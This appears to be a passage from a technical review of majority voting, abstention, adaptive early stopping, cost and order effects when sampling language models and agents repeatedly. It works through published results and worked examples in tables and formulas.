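| Model | One run | Vote of 3 | Vote of 10 | Accuracy if all 3 agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 78.0 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

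Voting over three runs added between 0.1 and 2.0 percentage points. With ten runs, Llama's gain grew to 4.4 points, while Gemini did slightly worse than with a single run.

Abstention raised accuracy much more for three of the models, to between 87% and 88%, but the system then answered only 54 to 62% of the questions. Out of every 100 questions, Claude's three runs agreed on about 62, and 54 of those answers were right. On the other 38, abstention avoided 10 wrong answers that a vote would have given, but it also withheld 28 right ones.

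Neither method helps much when the runs make the same mistake. Mehta calls a question consistently wrong if the ten runs took at most two different sequences of actions and their most common answer was wrong. These were 10% of the questions for Claude, 9% for GPT-5 and Gemini, and 5.5% for Llama. They made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, which fits with Llama gaining the most from voting.

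Gemini gained only 1.2 points from abstention. Mehta attributes this to a high ratio of questions it consistently got wrong to questions it got right despite taking four or more different paths. But this ratio was higher for Claude and GPT-5, which gained much more. The two shares were 9% and 14% for Gemini, 10% and 10.5% for Claude, and 9% and 7.5% for GPT-5.

The way the study compares answers may be part of the reason. Mehta counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it, but the formula for agreement requires two answers to be equal, so correct answers in different words can count as disagreement. Some of the disagreement was probably only in wording, because the published figures imply that when no two of Gemini's three answers matched, the one the system picked was still right about 76% of the time, compared with 72% when at least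 two matched. For Claude, the same calculation gives 70% and 84%.

### Why voting over runs gained so little

Mehta attributes the small gains to early wrong actions, such as searching for the wrong person. Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. Early mistakes alone aren't enough to cause this, because they can lead to different wrong answers. It can also happen without any early mistake, for example if every run finds the right text and misreads it.

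The data on when runs diverge also fit this simpler explanation. Llama's runs took different actions by the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was less accurate on questions where its runs split early (71.7%) than on those where they split later (85.8%), yet it gained more from voting than the other models did. This is probably because its runs varied more, so a wrong path in one run was less often the path of the majority.

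In a broader comparison, Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026), in *TRACE*, had several versions of two small Qwen models search for answers to 3,125 factual questions, including some from HotpotQA, and voted over 16 runs. The fine-tuned versions had learned from examples of successful searches, and others were trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by the average overlap between the texts that two runs found, where 1 means identical texts.

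| Model | One run | Vote of 16 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 24.6 | 38.1 | 0.36 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 36.6 | 46.0 | 0.56 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.87 |
| 14B, base | 29.5 | 42.6 | 0.50 |
| 14B, fine-tuned | 38.8 | 47.2 | 0.60 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 46.9 | 47.6 | 0.83 |

All of these agents can go wrong with their first search, but the gain from voting ranges from less than one point to more than 13. It was smallest for the agents whose runs kept finding the same texts. This suggests that Mehta's result applies to agents that repeat themselves, not to agents in general.

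Voting also helped on long web searches, where an early mistake can affect many later steps. Across three sets of such tasks, Zhou and colleagues report an average accuracy of 59.7% for one run and 75.5% for a vote of 16. However, the single-run figure counts runs that crashed or gave no answer as wrong, while the vote ignored them. A vote of two scored 65.5%, although two runs can only agree or tie. Unless the tie-breaking happened to favour right answers, this 5.8-point gain over a single run came from having another run to use when one failed. Some of the remaining gain may have come from this too, as may some of the gain for the base models in the table, which often failed to produce a usable answer.

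At least one of the 16 runs was right on 90.9% of the long tasks, so on about 15% of the long tasks the vote chose a wrong answer when a right one was available. Zhou and colleagues prove that this gap can persist even with unlimited independent runs. For example, if each run has a 0.2 probability of giving the right answer and a 0.5 probability of giving a particular wrong one, the right answer will eventually appear but will almost never win the vote. They trained a small model to choose a run based on the documents behind its answer and how those documents relate to what other runs found. The model chose a right answer on 78.6% of the tasks, closing about a fifth of the gap.

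Early actions probably matter, even if they don't explain why voting fails. *ParallelMuse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how uncertain several research agents were at each step and found the highest uncertainty near the beginning, before the agents had gathered any information. This suggests that runs are likely to diverge in their first steps, but it doesn't show that they diverge in the wrong direction. A direct test would replace the first search in failed runs with a better one and let the agent continue. Mehta only observed completed runs and acknowledges that they can't establish causes.

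### Agreement as a warning sign

Even when voting does not help, agreement can help separate reliable answers from doubtful ones. A common way to score disagreement as a warning sign is to measure how often it is higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect warning sign would score 1. In Mehta's experiment, the best measure of disagreement scored from 0.62 for Claude to 0.78 for Gemini.

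The number of different action sequences was the best warning that Gemini's answer was wrong. Gemini was right on 86.5% of the questions where its ten runs took at most two different sequences, and on 41.2% of those where they took four or more. Agreement on actions after two steps scored only 0.49 to 0.60, so a developer can't learn much by stopping the runs early and comparing them.

Disagreement between runs predicted errors better than the models' own confidence ratings did. On 100 questions with five runs each, Claude, GPT-5 and Llama rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100 after each run. These ratings scored 0.48 to 0.55 at predicting errors, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for disagreement.

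*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar pattern in agents that schedule meetings, retrieve data and combine several tools. The study covered 19 tasks, six models and 1,140 runs. Where the runs tended to call the same tools in the same order, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% where the order or choice of tools varied. Differences in the arguments that the agents passed to the tools were not significantly related to success. A developer comparing runs may therefore learn more from the sequence of tools than from the exact text of each call.

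Part of the link between agreement and accuracy exists because easy questions produce both. Mehta sorted the questions by how often all four models answered them correctly. Among the 132 easiest, Gemini, Llama and GPT-5 were still 7 to 17 points more accurate on the questions they handled consistently, but Claude showed no difference. So forcing an agent to behave more consistently, for example by lowering the temperature, won't necessarily make it more accurate. In a small test with 20 questions, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero reduced the number of different paths for all four models but changed accuracy by no more than two points. Low agreement can still serve as a warning, since a developer usually doesn't know beforehand which questions are hard.

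Runs can also agree because of a technical fault. At first, more than 99% of Gemini's runs had identical action sequences and were effectively copies of one run, because the service didn't fully apply the temperature until Mehta also set top-p to 0.95.

The study is a workshop paper, and its results on voting and abstention all come from HotpotQA. Claude's accuracy there falls from 81.5% to 43.6% if answers must match the reference exactly, although the link between consistency and accuracy remains. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the answers scored as consistently wrong were in fact correct, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". The study also ran each model five times on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench. Ranking the models by how much the length of their runs varied gave the same order as on HotpotQA, from Claude with the least variation to Llama with the most. But Mehta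 has no success rates for the full set of tasks, so this check doesn't show whether voting or abstention works for programming.

### When one mistake costs more than another

As the earlier payment example showed, the most common answer isn't always the best choice when one mistake costs much more than another. Suppose an agent decides whether to approve payments, where wrongly approving one costs 9 and wrongly refusing one costs 1. Let P be the probability that approval is right. The expected costs are

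approve: 9 × (1 − P)

refuse: 1 × P

Approval is cheaper if 9 × (1 − P) is less than P, which means that P must be above 0.9. In general, if a wrong approval costs a and a wrong refusal costs r, the system should approve only when

P > a / (a + r)

If wrongly approving a payment is as bad as wrongly refusing one, the threshold is 50% and the agent should pick the more likely option. If wrongly approving is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90%, so the agent should refuse a payment that is 85% likely to be legitimate.

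The vote share measures only how often the agent approves a payment. An agent that doesn't recognise a certain kind of fraud may approve a fraudulent payment every time, so approval in nine runs out of ten doesn't mean that P is 0.9.

In Mehta's data, when all five runs agreed, the answer was right 90.2% of the time for GPT-5, 88.7% for Llama, 88.4% for Claude and 74.3% for Gemini. On average, the share of runs that agreed differed from the accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. The unanimous decisions of the nine models in Kohli's study were about as reliable as GPT-5's in Mehta's data.

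A few runs also give a poor estimate of the vote share. An agent that approves a payment in only 37% of its runs will approve it in three runs out of three about 5% of the time.

Approvals and refusals with the same margin can also differ in reliability. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studied panels of models that judge whether computer programs are correct. In clear votes, the panels rejected 7.5% of the correct programs and accepted 39.1% of the incorrect ones. In votes close enough for one judge to decide, these rates rose to 33.7% and 53.6%. About 80% of the programs were correct. If that was also true in the close votes, a narrow acceptance was right about 84% of the time and a narrow rejection only 25%.

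To use votes as probabilities, a developer has to check them against outcomes by running the agent on past cases whose right decision is known, with the same prompt and number of runs. The developer then works out how often the agent was right at each vote count, separately for approvals and refusals. To show with 95% confidence that unanimous approvals are right more than 90% of the time, the developer needs at least 29 of them with no mistakes, or 46 with one.

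Mehta presents it as an advantage that agreement needs no such labelled cases, and it needs none to decide which answers to hold back first. But measuring the accuracy of the remaining answers does require them. The 87 to 88% accuracy is known only because HotpotQA has an answer key, and the votes would not have shown that Gemini's figure was 73%.

The check also stops being valid when the mix of cases changes. Suppose unanimous approvals are 95% reliable when one payment in ten is fraudulent. If fraud rises to one payment in five and the agent behaves as before, the approvals are only 89% reliable, which is below the threshold.

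### Majority, unanimity, veto or referral

Once the developer knows how harmful each kind of error is, they can choose how many approvals to require. Li and Hai prove that, for a given group of voters, the best number of required approvals never falls as wrong approvals become more harmful or bad proposals more common. In one of their examples, each voter approves 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones.

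The table applies these rates to five runs of the payment agent, with 50 good and 50 bad payments and costs of 9 and 1. In the "even" columns, the agent has a 25% chance of approving each bad payment. In the "concentrated" columns, the average is still 25%, but the chance is 95% for a fifth of the bad payments and 7.5% for the rest.

| Approvals required | Good approved (%) | Bad approved, even (%) | Total cost, even | Bad approved, concentrated (%) | Total cost, concentrated |
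|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 100.0 | 76.3 | 343 | 45.8 | 206 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3 | 36.7 | 166 | 23.9 | 108 |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2 | 10.4 | 49 | 20.3 | 94 |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7 | 1.6 | 20 | 19.6 | 101 |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8 | 0.1 | 34 | 15.5 | 103 |

If the errors are spread evenly, requiring four approvals is best. A simple majority lets too many bad payments through, and unanimity blocks two thirds of the good ones. If the errors are concentrated, no number of approvals works well, and refusing every payment would cost 50, which is less than any rule costs in the last column. Unanimity lets through 15.5% of the bad payments, compared with 0.1% when errors are spread evenly, because when one run approves a bad payment, all five usually do. Repeated runs of one model are probably closer to this case, because resampling rarely changed a model's decisions in Li and Hai's data.

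When errors are concentrated, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote. In the example, a payment with exactly four approvals is 91% likely to be legitimate, but one with all five is only 68% likely to be. This happens because good payments usually draw at least one objection, while the most deceptive bad ones often draw none. Li and Hai show that this reversal can occur when voters' errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones. The reversal isn't the usual pattern, and in Mehta's data stricter agreement went with higher accuracy. But its possibility is another reason to check each vote count against outcomes.

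A single-vote veto approves the same cases as a unanimity rule, but it refuses the rest, while a unanimity rule with abstention leaves them undecided. A veto is suitable when refusing does little harm. It also becomes stricter with every added run, because each one is another chance for a mistaken objection. If a run approves a good payment 80% of the time, ten independent runs all approve it only 11% of the time.

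Requiring several objections is a compromise. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models judge whether language model outputs were valid. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid outputs. Rejecting an output when at least four models objected caught 30.9% and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Even so, more than two thirds of the invalid outputs passed, because most of the models tended to approve almost everything. Repeated runs of a single model would probably produce even fewer independent objections.

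The rule must also cover missing votes. In the same study, requiring ten approvals out of 14 did slightly worse than the veto because it counted missing votes as rejections. Missing votes are common among agents. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, about 28% of one agent's runs on a set of difficult web searches ended without a usable answer. If two of five runs crash and the other three approve a payment, a program that ignores the crashes will report a unanimous vote.

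The system can also refer the decision to a person. Suppose a review costs 0.5 and the reviewer is always right. Referral then has a lower expected cost than refusing if P is above 50%, and a lower expected cost than approving if 9 × (1 − P) is above 0.5, which means P is below 94.4%. The system should therefore refuse below 50%, approve above 94.4% and refer everything in between. If a review costs 0.9 or more, referral never lowers the expected cost. When reviewers make mistakes, the developer has to add the expected cost of those mistakes to the cost of the review.

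In Mehta's experiment, a vote would have been wrong on about 27% of the questions on which Claude's three runs disagreed. By the same reasoning, abstaining on all of those questions and passing them to a reliable person would have been worthwhile if each review cost less than about 27% as much as a wrong answer.

If reviewers see only the disagreements, nobody reviews the unanimous mistakes. Claude's three-run vote got 18 of every 100 questions wrong, and about eight of those 18 had unanimous answers. A developer can also send reviewers a random sample of unanimous decisions to find such errors and estimate how reliable unanimous votes are.

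## What voting costs and when to stop sampling

Voting over ten samples requires the model to write ten answers instead of one, and an agent that votes this way before each of 50 actions calls the model 500 times. Developers can reduce the cost by sampling only until the result is fairly certain, by giving some samples more weight, or by voting only on questions where a vote is likely to help. They can also spend the money on alternatives such as longer reasoning or a model that checks the answers.

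### What a vote costs

Providers usually charge one price for each token the model reads and a higher one for each token it writes. If every sample reads a prompt of R tokens and writes W tokens, a vote over m samples costs

m × (R × reading price + W × writing price)

For example, suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written (invented prices). A refund decision with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token response then costs 0.9 cents, and ten samples cost 9 cents.

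Because all the samples share one prompt, the provider can process it once and reuse the result, a technique called prompt caching. If rereading a cached prompt costs a tenth of the normal price, the ten samples cost 5.8 cents. Caching doesn't reduce the 5 cents for writing the responses, so it helps less with models that reason at length. If each response has 5,000 tokens, ten samples cost 51 cents with caching and 54 cents without.

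Sampling in parallel saves time but not computation, and the vote may still have to wait for the slowest sample. If one response in ten is unusually long, a vote over ten samples includes at least one such response 65% of the time.

An agent's costs grow faster because its prompt includes the history of the task. Suppose the prompt starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 at each of 50 steps, and each proposed action is 200 tokens long. The table uses the same invented prices and assumes that caching works perfectly.

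| | One sample per step | Ten samples per step |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 50 | 500 |
| Tokens read | 1.3 million | 13.3 million |
| Tokens written | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost without caching | $2.75 | $27.50 |
| Cost with caching | $0.46 | $3.74 |

Most of this cost comes from reading, so caching saves far more here than in the refund example. Ten complete runs would also take 500 calls but cost about $4.60 with caching, because each run builds up its own history.

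Universal self-consistency adds a selection call whose prompt includes the original question and every sampled response. Eight responses of 500 tokens each add 4,000 tokens to that prompt. Computation grows faster for methods that compare responses in pairs, since eight responses form 28 pairs.

Extra samples often improve accuracy very little. In Loo's test of Gemini 2.5 Pro on competition mathematics, going from one sample to three took about 170 extra responses for each additional right answer, and going from three to 15 took 3,000.

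### Stopping when the leader is unlikely to change

The safest way to save samples is to stop once the remaining ones can't change the winner. In a vote over five samples, three matching answers settle the result. If the model chooses between two options and picks one with probability 0.9, the vote needs an average of 3.3 samples. If that probability is 0.6, the vote needs 4.1.

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed a method called Adaptive-Consistency that saves more by accepting a small risk. After each sample, a program compares the leader's votes, v₁, with the runner-up's, v₂, and ignores all other answers. Let θ be the leader's true share of the samples that give one of these two answers. The program initially treats all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the votes, the probability of each value is proportional to

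θ^v₁ · (1 − θ)^v₂

which is a Beta distribution. Sampling stops when the probability that θ is above one half exceeds 0.95, or when the number of samples reaches a limit. After four matching votes, for example, this probability is 1 − (½)⁵, or 96.9%, so the program stops. The table shows the lead that the rule requires in other cases.

| Votes for the runner-up | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
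| Votes the leader needs | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 sets of questions with three now-old models, including GPT-3.5. Outside programming, the limit was 40 samples. The rule used an average of 13.8 samples for mathematics, where accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points, and 15.8 for commonsense questions, where it fell by 0.2. GPT-3.5 needed 10 samples on average, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7. The rule saved the most samples on true-or-false logic expressions, where about five did as well as 40.

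With a threshold of 0.95, the rule can still pick the model's most common answer less than 95% of the time on some questions, because the program checks the votes after every sample and each check is another chance to stop on a misleading lead. If the likelier of two options has a probability of 0.55, the rule stops on the other one within the first 15 samples more than 8% of the time. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes newer rules based on anytime-valid inference, a branch of statistics whose guarantees hold however often the program checks. One rule certifies that the leading answer has more than half of the model's total probability, and another certifies that it is the single most common answer.

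Early stopping also saves the most sampling on questions where the samples agree, whether or not they are right. If a model always approves a certain kind of fraud, the rule stops after four approvals. Aggarwal and colleagues expect their method to fail wherever ordinary self-consistency fails. If two actions are equally good and the model picks each half of the time, the rule may keep sampling up to the limit, although it doesn't matter which action wins. A developer can reduce this waste by lowering the limit for such decisions.

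Stopping early also means waiting for some answers before requesting more. *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (2025) keeps the speed of parallel sampling by starting all responses together and cutting off those unlikely to add anything useful. A simpler compromise is to request four samples at once and continue only if they disagree. If the model chooses one of two options with probability 0.9, all four samples agree about 66% of the time.

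### How long it takes to lead by k votes

MAKER's rule of stopping when one answer leads by k votes also adapts the number of samples to the question. With two options, let p be the probability that a sample gives the likelier one, and let P be the chance that this option wins, from the formula given for MAKER. The expected number of votes is then

k(2P − 1) / (2p − 1)

Each vote raises the likelier option's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one otherwise, so the lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average. When voting stops, the lead is k with probability P and −k otherwise, so its average is k(2P − 1). Dividing this by 2p − 1 gives the formula for the expected number of votes.

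The table applies this to k = 3. The last column gives the size of a fixed vote that picks the likelier option about as often.

| p | Chance that the likelier option wins (%) | Average votes | Fixed vote of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 77.1 | 8.1 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 92.7 | 6.4 | 11 to 13 |
| 0.8 | 98.5 | 4.8 | 9 to 11 |
| 0.9 | 99.9 | 3.7 | 7 to 9 |

If p were 0.9 at every step, the 50-step agent would need about 187 calls with this rule instead of 500. When p is exactly one half, the formula divides zero by zero, but the average number of votes is k², or nine for k = 3.

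The required lead is constant here, while Adaptive-Consistency requires a larger lead in a close vote. A constant lead makes sense if p is known, because only the margin matters then, as an earlier section showed. Adaptive-Consistency treats p as unknown, and a long, close vote suggests that p is near one half, so a lead of three is weaker evidence after 21 votes than after three.

### Giving confident answers more weight

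In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number of samples with a three-step method that weights the votes.

1. After each response, ask the model whether its answer is right, and record the probability it gives to "1" (right) instead of "0" (wrong). This is the confidence score cᵢ.
2. Convert the scores into weights proportional to exp(cᵢ / T), where T is a setting that controls how much confidence matters.
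3. Add up the weights for each answer and return the answer with the highest total.

A very large T gives every response the same weight, as in a plain vote, while a T close to zero selects the response with the highest confidence. The extra question adds little computation because the model has already processed the response and only needs to process about 20 more tokens and generate one.

Across nine open models and four sets of mathematics and reasoning questions, a weighted vote over five samples was as accurate on average as a plain vote over 8.4, so it needed 41% fewer samples. A weighted vote over ten samples matched a plain vote over 18.6, which is 46% fewer. When both votes used the same number of samples, however, the weighted vote was only 1.6% more accurate in relative terms with five samples and 1.1% with ten. The reduction in samples looks large because a plain vote improves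 slowly after the first few samples, so it needs many more to match even a small gain in accuracy.

In a hypothetical example from Taubenfeld and colleagues, a model answers a two-option question correctly 60% of the time, so a plain vote needs about 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. If right answers had twice the weight of wrong ones, fewer than ten samples would be enough. This weighting assumes the model can always tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In their experiments, when one response to a question was right and another wrong, the right one had the higher confidence 62.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

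Althoubi found no significant benefit from confidence weights in 280 comparisons. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, since Althoubi's question sets had 83 to 500 questions, too few to detect a gain of about 1% reliably. But Althoubi also found that one measure of confidence, the probability of the answer's own tokens, can be misleading. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, high confidence was associated with right answers when the model answered directly but with wrong ones when it reasoned first. A developer therefore needs cases with known answers to check the weights as well as to choose T. Neither study tested decisions without an answer key.

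### When a vote makes small models worse

Voting can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens with two small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They tested each model at 16-bit precision and in a compressed 4-bit version on 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500, comparing greedy decoding with a vote over five samples. The table gives percentages of all problems.

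| Model | Test | Greedy | Vote | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit | GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.5 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen, 4-bit | GSM8K | 20.5 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemma, 16-bit | GSM8K | 37.5 | 44.5 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | GSM8K | 15.0 | 17.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 18.0 | 19.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
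| Gemma, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 22.5 | 28.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Voting replaced a correct greedy-decoding answer with a wrong one on 3 to 10.5% of the problems, but in seven of the eight settings it corrected more answers than it lost. In the eighth, it lost 14 answers and corrected 8, scoring 3 points below greedy decoding. That result comes from a single set of samples, and a gap of this size could easily be chance.

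In 80 to 90% of the cases where the vote lost a right answer, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Such a narrow result often depends on luck. Yang and colleagues expect votes with more samples to lose fewer right answers, but they didn't test this.

They also built a gate that decides whether a vote is worthwhile. The model first gives a greedy answer. A small statistical model then estimates whether voting would correct it, using the token probabilities of that answer and simple features of the prompt, such as its length. If the estimate is low, the system keeps the greedy answer. The expected cost, counted in responses, is

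1 + (m − 1) × share of prompts sent to a vote

The gate skipped 45 to 99% of the votes. This removed 36 to 79% of the computation if the greedy answer serves as one of the m votes, or 25 to 79% if it can't.

The gate kept 98.1 to 98.8% of the accuracy of always voting. These figures are uncertain because the lower bounds of their 95% confidence intervals range from 76 to 86%, and Yang and colleagues chose the gate's threshold on the same problems they used to evaluate it. The gate also had little room to help Qwen, since greedy decoding alone kept 95% of the vote's accuracy at 16 bits and 97% at 4 bits, with a fifth of the computation of five votes. The gate seems more useful for Gemma, where greedy decoding alone kept only 83 to 85%.

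### Reasoning models

Many current models reason at length before they answer, so each sample takes more compute but is usually more accurate. Althoubi compared four of these reasoning models with four models that don't reason at length. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in each group, and the reasoning models gained less because they had fewer errors to correct.

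Two of the Qwen3 models in this study can run with or without reasoning, and reasoning made their wrong answers more alike. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, two wrong answers to the same question matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without. When a decision has few options, this makes the remaining mistakes harder to outvote. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average across the five test sets.

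These comparisons match the number of samples but not the number of tokens. A developer with a fixed budget may be choosing between many short attempts and a single longer one.

#### Longer reasoning, revision and debate

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared voting over three, six or nine separate attempts with making the same number of attempts in sequence, each building on the previous ones. Across five open models tested on competition mathematics and science questions, the sequential method did better in 43 of 45 settings. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B solved 76.7% of a set of mathematics problems with sequential attempts and 30.0% with voting.

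Each attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens, which is very short for such problems. A separate attempt that reaches the limit may have no answer to contribute, while a sequence can continue the work in its next attempt. The large gaps may therefore reflect unfinished reasoning more than a weakness of voting. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) gave each attempt more room, but on olympiad-level mathematics, a vote over 16 attempts of 16,000 tokens each still did significantly worse than one line of reasoning with the same total of 256,000 tokens. That line of reasoning used a method that repeatedly summarizes the reasoning so far, so it wasn't simply a longer response.

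*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for mid-sized reasoning models. When researchers prompted a model to keep thinking, its accuracy rose and then fell. Splitting the same budget among several attempts and taking a majority vote worked better. One explanation that fits all three studies is that more reasoning helps a model that hasn't finished the problem but can harm one that has.

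Asking a model to revise its own answer seems a poor use of money, at least for small models. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared repeated sampling with two such methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, at their actual token cost. Both did worse than repeated sampling in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), voting did at least as well as a debate in which several copies of a model read each other's answers, and the debate did better than one longer chain of reasoning. That comparison matched only the number of tokens written, so counting the tokens that debaters read would make voting look better still.

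#### A checker or a stronger model

A model that checks answers can choose a right one that few samples gave. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, tested whether this is worth the cost. If writing a solution costs 1 and each check costs λ, then S solutions with V checks each cost

S × (1 + λV)

In the main test, each solution got 32 checks, and a check was about twice as long as a solution. Generating and checking one solution therefore took about as much computation as sampling 65 solutions for a vote. With Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, checking matched the vote's accuracy with a quarter as many solutions but eight times as much computation. Beating the vote's best result by 3.8% took 128 times as much computation as the vote.

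The gap was smaller for QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length. Its checker needed four times the computation to match the vote and 16 times to beat it by 2.5%. Checking also helped more on hard problems, where the most common answer is more often wrong. Voting was the better choice when computation was limited, and a checker became useful when adding votes no longer helped.

A program can check answers much more cheaply. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses*, the system that tested its programs on solved examples correctly answered 57.5% of the visual puzzles at 25 cents each, with two submissions allowed. Having it look for new patterns after a failed test raised this to 67.25%, at 62 cents each. Further gains depended on finding better candidates, because the tests already selected among the existing candidates about as well as possible.

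There is less evidence on whether to spend a budget on more votes or on a stronger model. Singhi and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which many samples from a smaller model beat a larger model on the same budget. Prices and models have changed greatly since then, so a developer has to repeat the comparison. If the stronger model costs ten times as much per answer, a fair test compares one answer from it with ten votes from the cheaper model. More votes won't correct the cheaper model's systematic errors.

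### What the samples buy when there is no answer key

All of these comparisons use questions with known answers. For a value judgment, or a choice between several defensible actions, a developer can't say that ten votes are more accurate than one. The developer can measure repeatability, the chance that two separate votes on the same prompt give the same answer. If the option that wins a large vote has a probability P of winning one vote, and there are only two options, this chance is

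P² + (1 − P)²

The weaker the model's preference, the more samples each vote needs to give repeatable results. When the model picks one option 90% of the time, two single samples agree 82% of the time, and two votes of five samples each agree 98% of the time. When it picks one option only 60% of the time, two votes of five samples each agree just 57% of the time, and reaching the 83% mentioned earlier takes 41 samples per vote.

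Repeatability can be valuable, for example if a company wants to treat identical refund requests alike, but there are ways to get it that take less computation than voting. The company can store its first decision and reuse it, or use greedy decoding, which needs only one response and nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Voting also favours the model's most common answer, but without an answer key nobody can measure whether that answer is better than the greedy one.

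## Whether the most common choice survives changes of order, wording and access

Even when a decision has no right answer, a developer can measure whether the result of a vote is stable, which can mean three things:

- The same option wins again when the developer draws new samples from the same prompt.
- The same option wins when an irrelevant feature of the prompt changes, such as the order of the options, the wording, or the software that passes the question to the model.
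- The same value wins when the trade-off appears in another situation. For example, a model that puts fairness before efficiency when it assigns shifts may or may not do so when it divides a budget.

A vote under one fixed prompt tests only whether new samples give the same winner. If all 20 samples choose the same one of two options, the developer can be 95% confident that the model picks it at least 86% of the time under that prompt. But the model may pick the other option just as reliably when their order is reversed.

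### Twenty votes for B in either order

Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found such a case in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. They tested nine models on 18 dilemmas, each a choice between two values, such as consistency and mercy or confidentiality and care. No law or rule settled the dilemmas. The prompts were in Korean, and models had to reply with a single letter. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times. Half of the prompts labelled a given option A and the other half B, a standard precaution called counterbalancing.

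One dilemma sets fairness against the aggregate outcome. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 samples when B stood for the aggregate outcome, and in all 20 when B stood for fairness. A majority vote therefore picks opposite winners in the two orders, each unanimously. Pooling the samples gives each option 20 votes, as if the model were indifferent. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, changed its letter when the labels changed and chose fairness in 93% of its answers.

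Position lock means that a model gives the same letter regardless of which option that letter labels. The table shows how often, in percent, a model might choose an option X under four invented patterns of behaviour.

| Behaviour | X labelled A | X labelled B | Both orders pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady preference for X | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Indifference | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Position lock on B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
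| Strong pull toward A, slight lean toward X | 100 | 10 | 55 |

Indifference and position lock give the same pooled figure, although the model's answers are completely different in the two cases. The last row is a greater problem for voting. With 50 samples in each order, X wins the pooled vote 99.5% of the time, because it gets all 50 votes in one order and needs only one in the other. But when X is labelled B, the model chooses the alternative nine times out of ten. Balancing the order therefore doesn't make the winner a stable preference, and the developer has to look at each order separately.

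Won and colleagues show how the same problem distorts a common measure of how strongly a model commits to its choices. If P is the share of a model's answers that choose the first of the two values, the measure is the average over all dilemmas of

2 × |P − ½|

The score is 1 if the model always makes the same choice on each dilemma and 0 if its choices split evenly on every dilemma. Opus scored 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where its letter changed with the labels. On the other eleven, it favoured the same letter in both orders and averaged 0.17, which pulled its overall score down to 0.34 and made its preferences look weak.

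Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas had a correlation of −0.986 with this measure. Won and colleagues caution against treating this as a discovery. The two numbers are linked by construction, because a locked dilemma has a P near one half and adds almost nothing to the measure.

Some apparent locks are also due to chance. Won and colleagues count a dilemma as locked if the more common letter is the same in both orders. A model that answers at random meets this condition on 34% of dilemmas, or about six out of 18. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 and Opus on 11, and chance is unlikely to produce either result. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, but a model answering at random would be locked on at least nine about 12% of the time, so Won and colleagues leave open whether its result is due to chance. GPT-5.5 wasn't locked on any.

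This count ignores the size of the majorities, so a letter chosen 11 times out of 20 in both orders counts as much as one chosen 20 times out of 20. Chance can't explain Opus's answers to the fairness dilemma, since a model choosing between two letters at random would give the same letter all 40 times only about once in 550 billion attempts.

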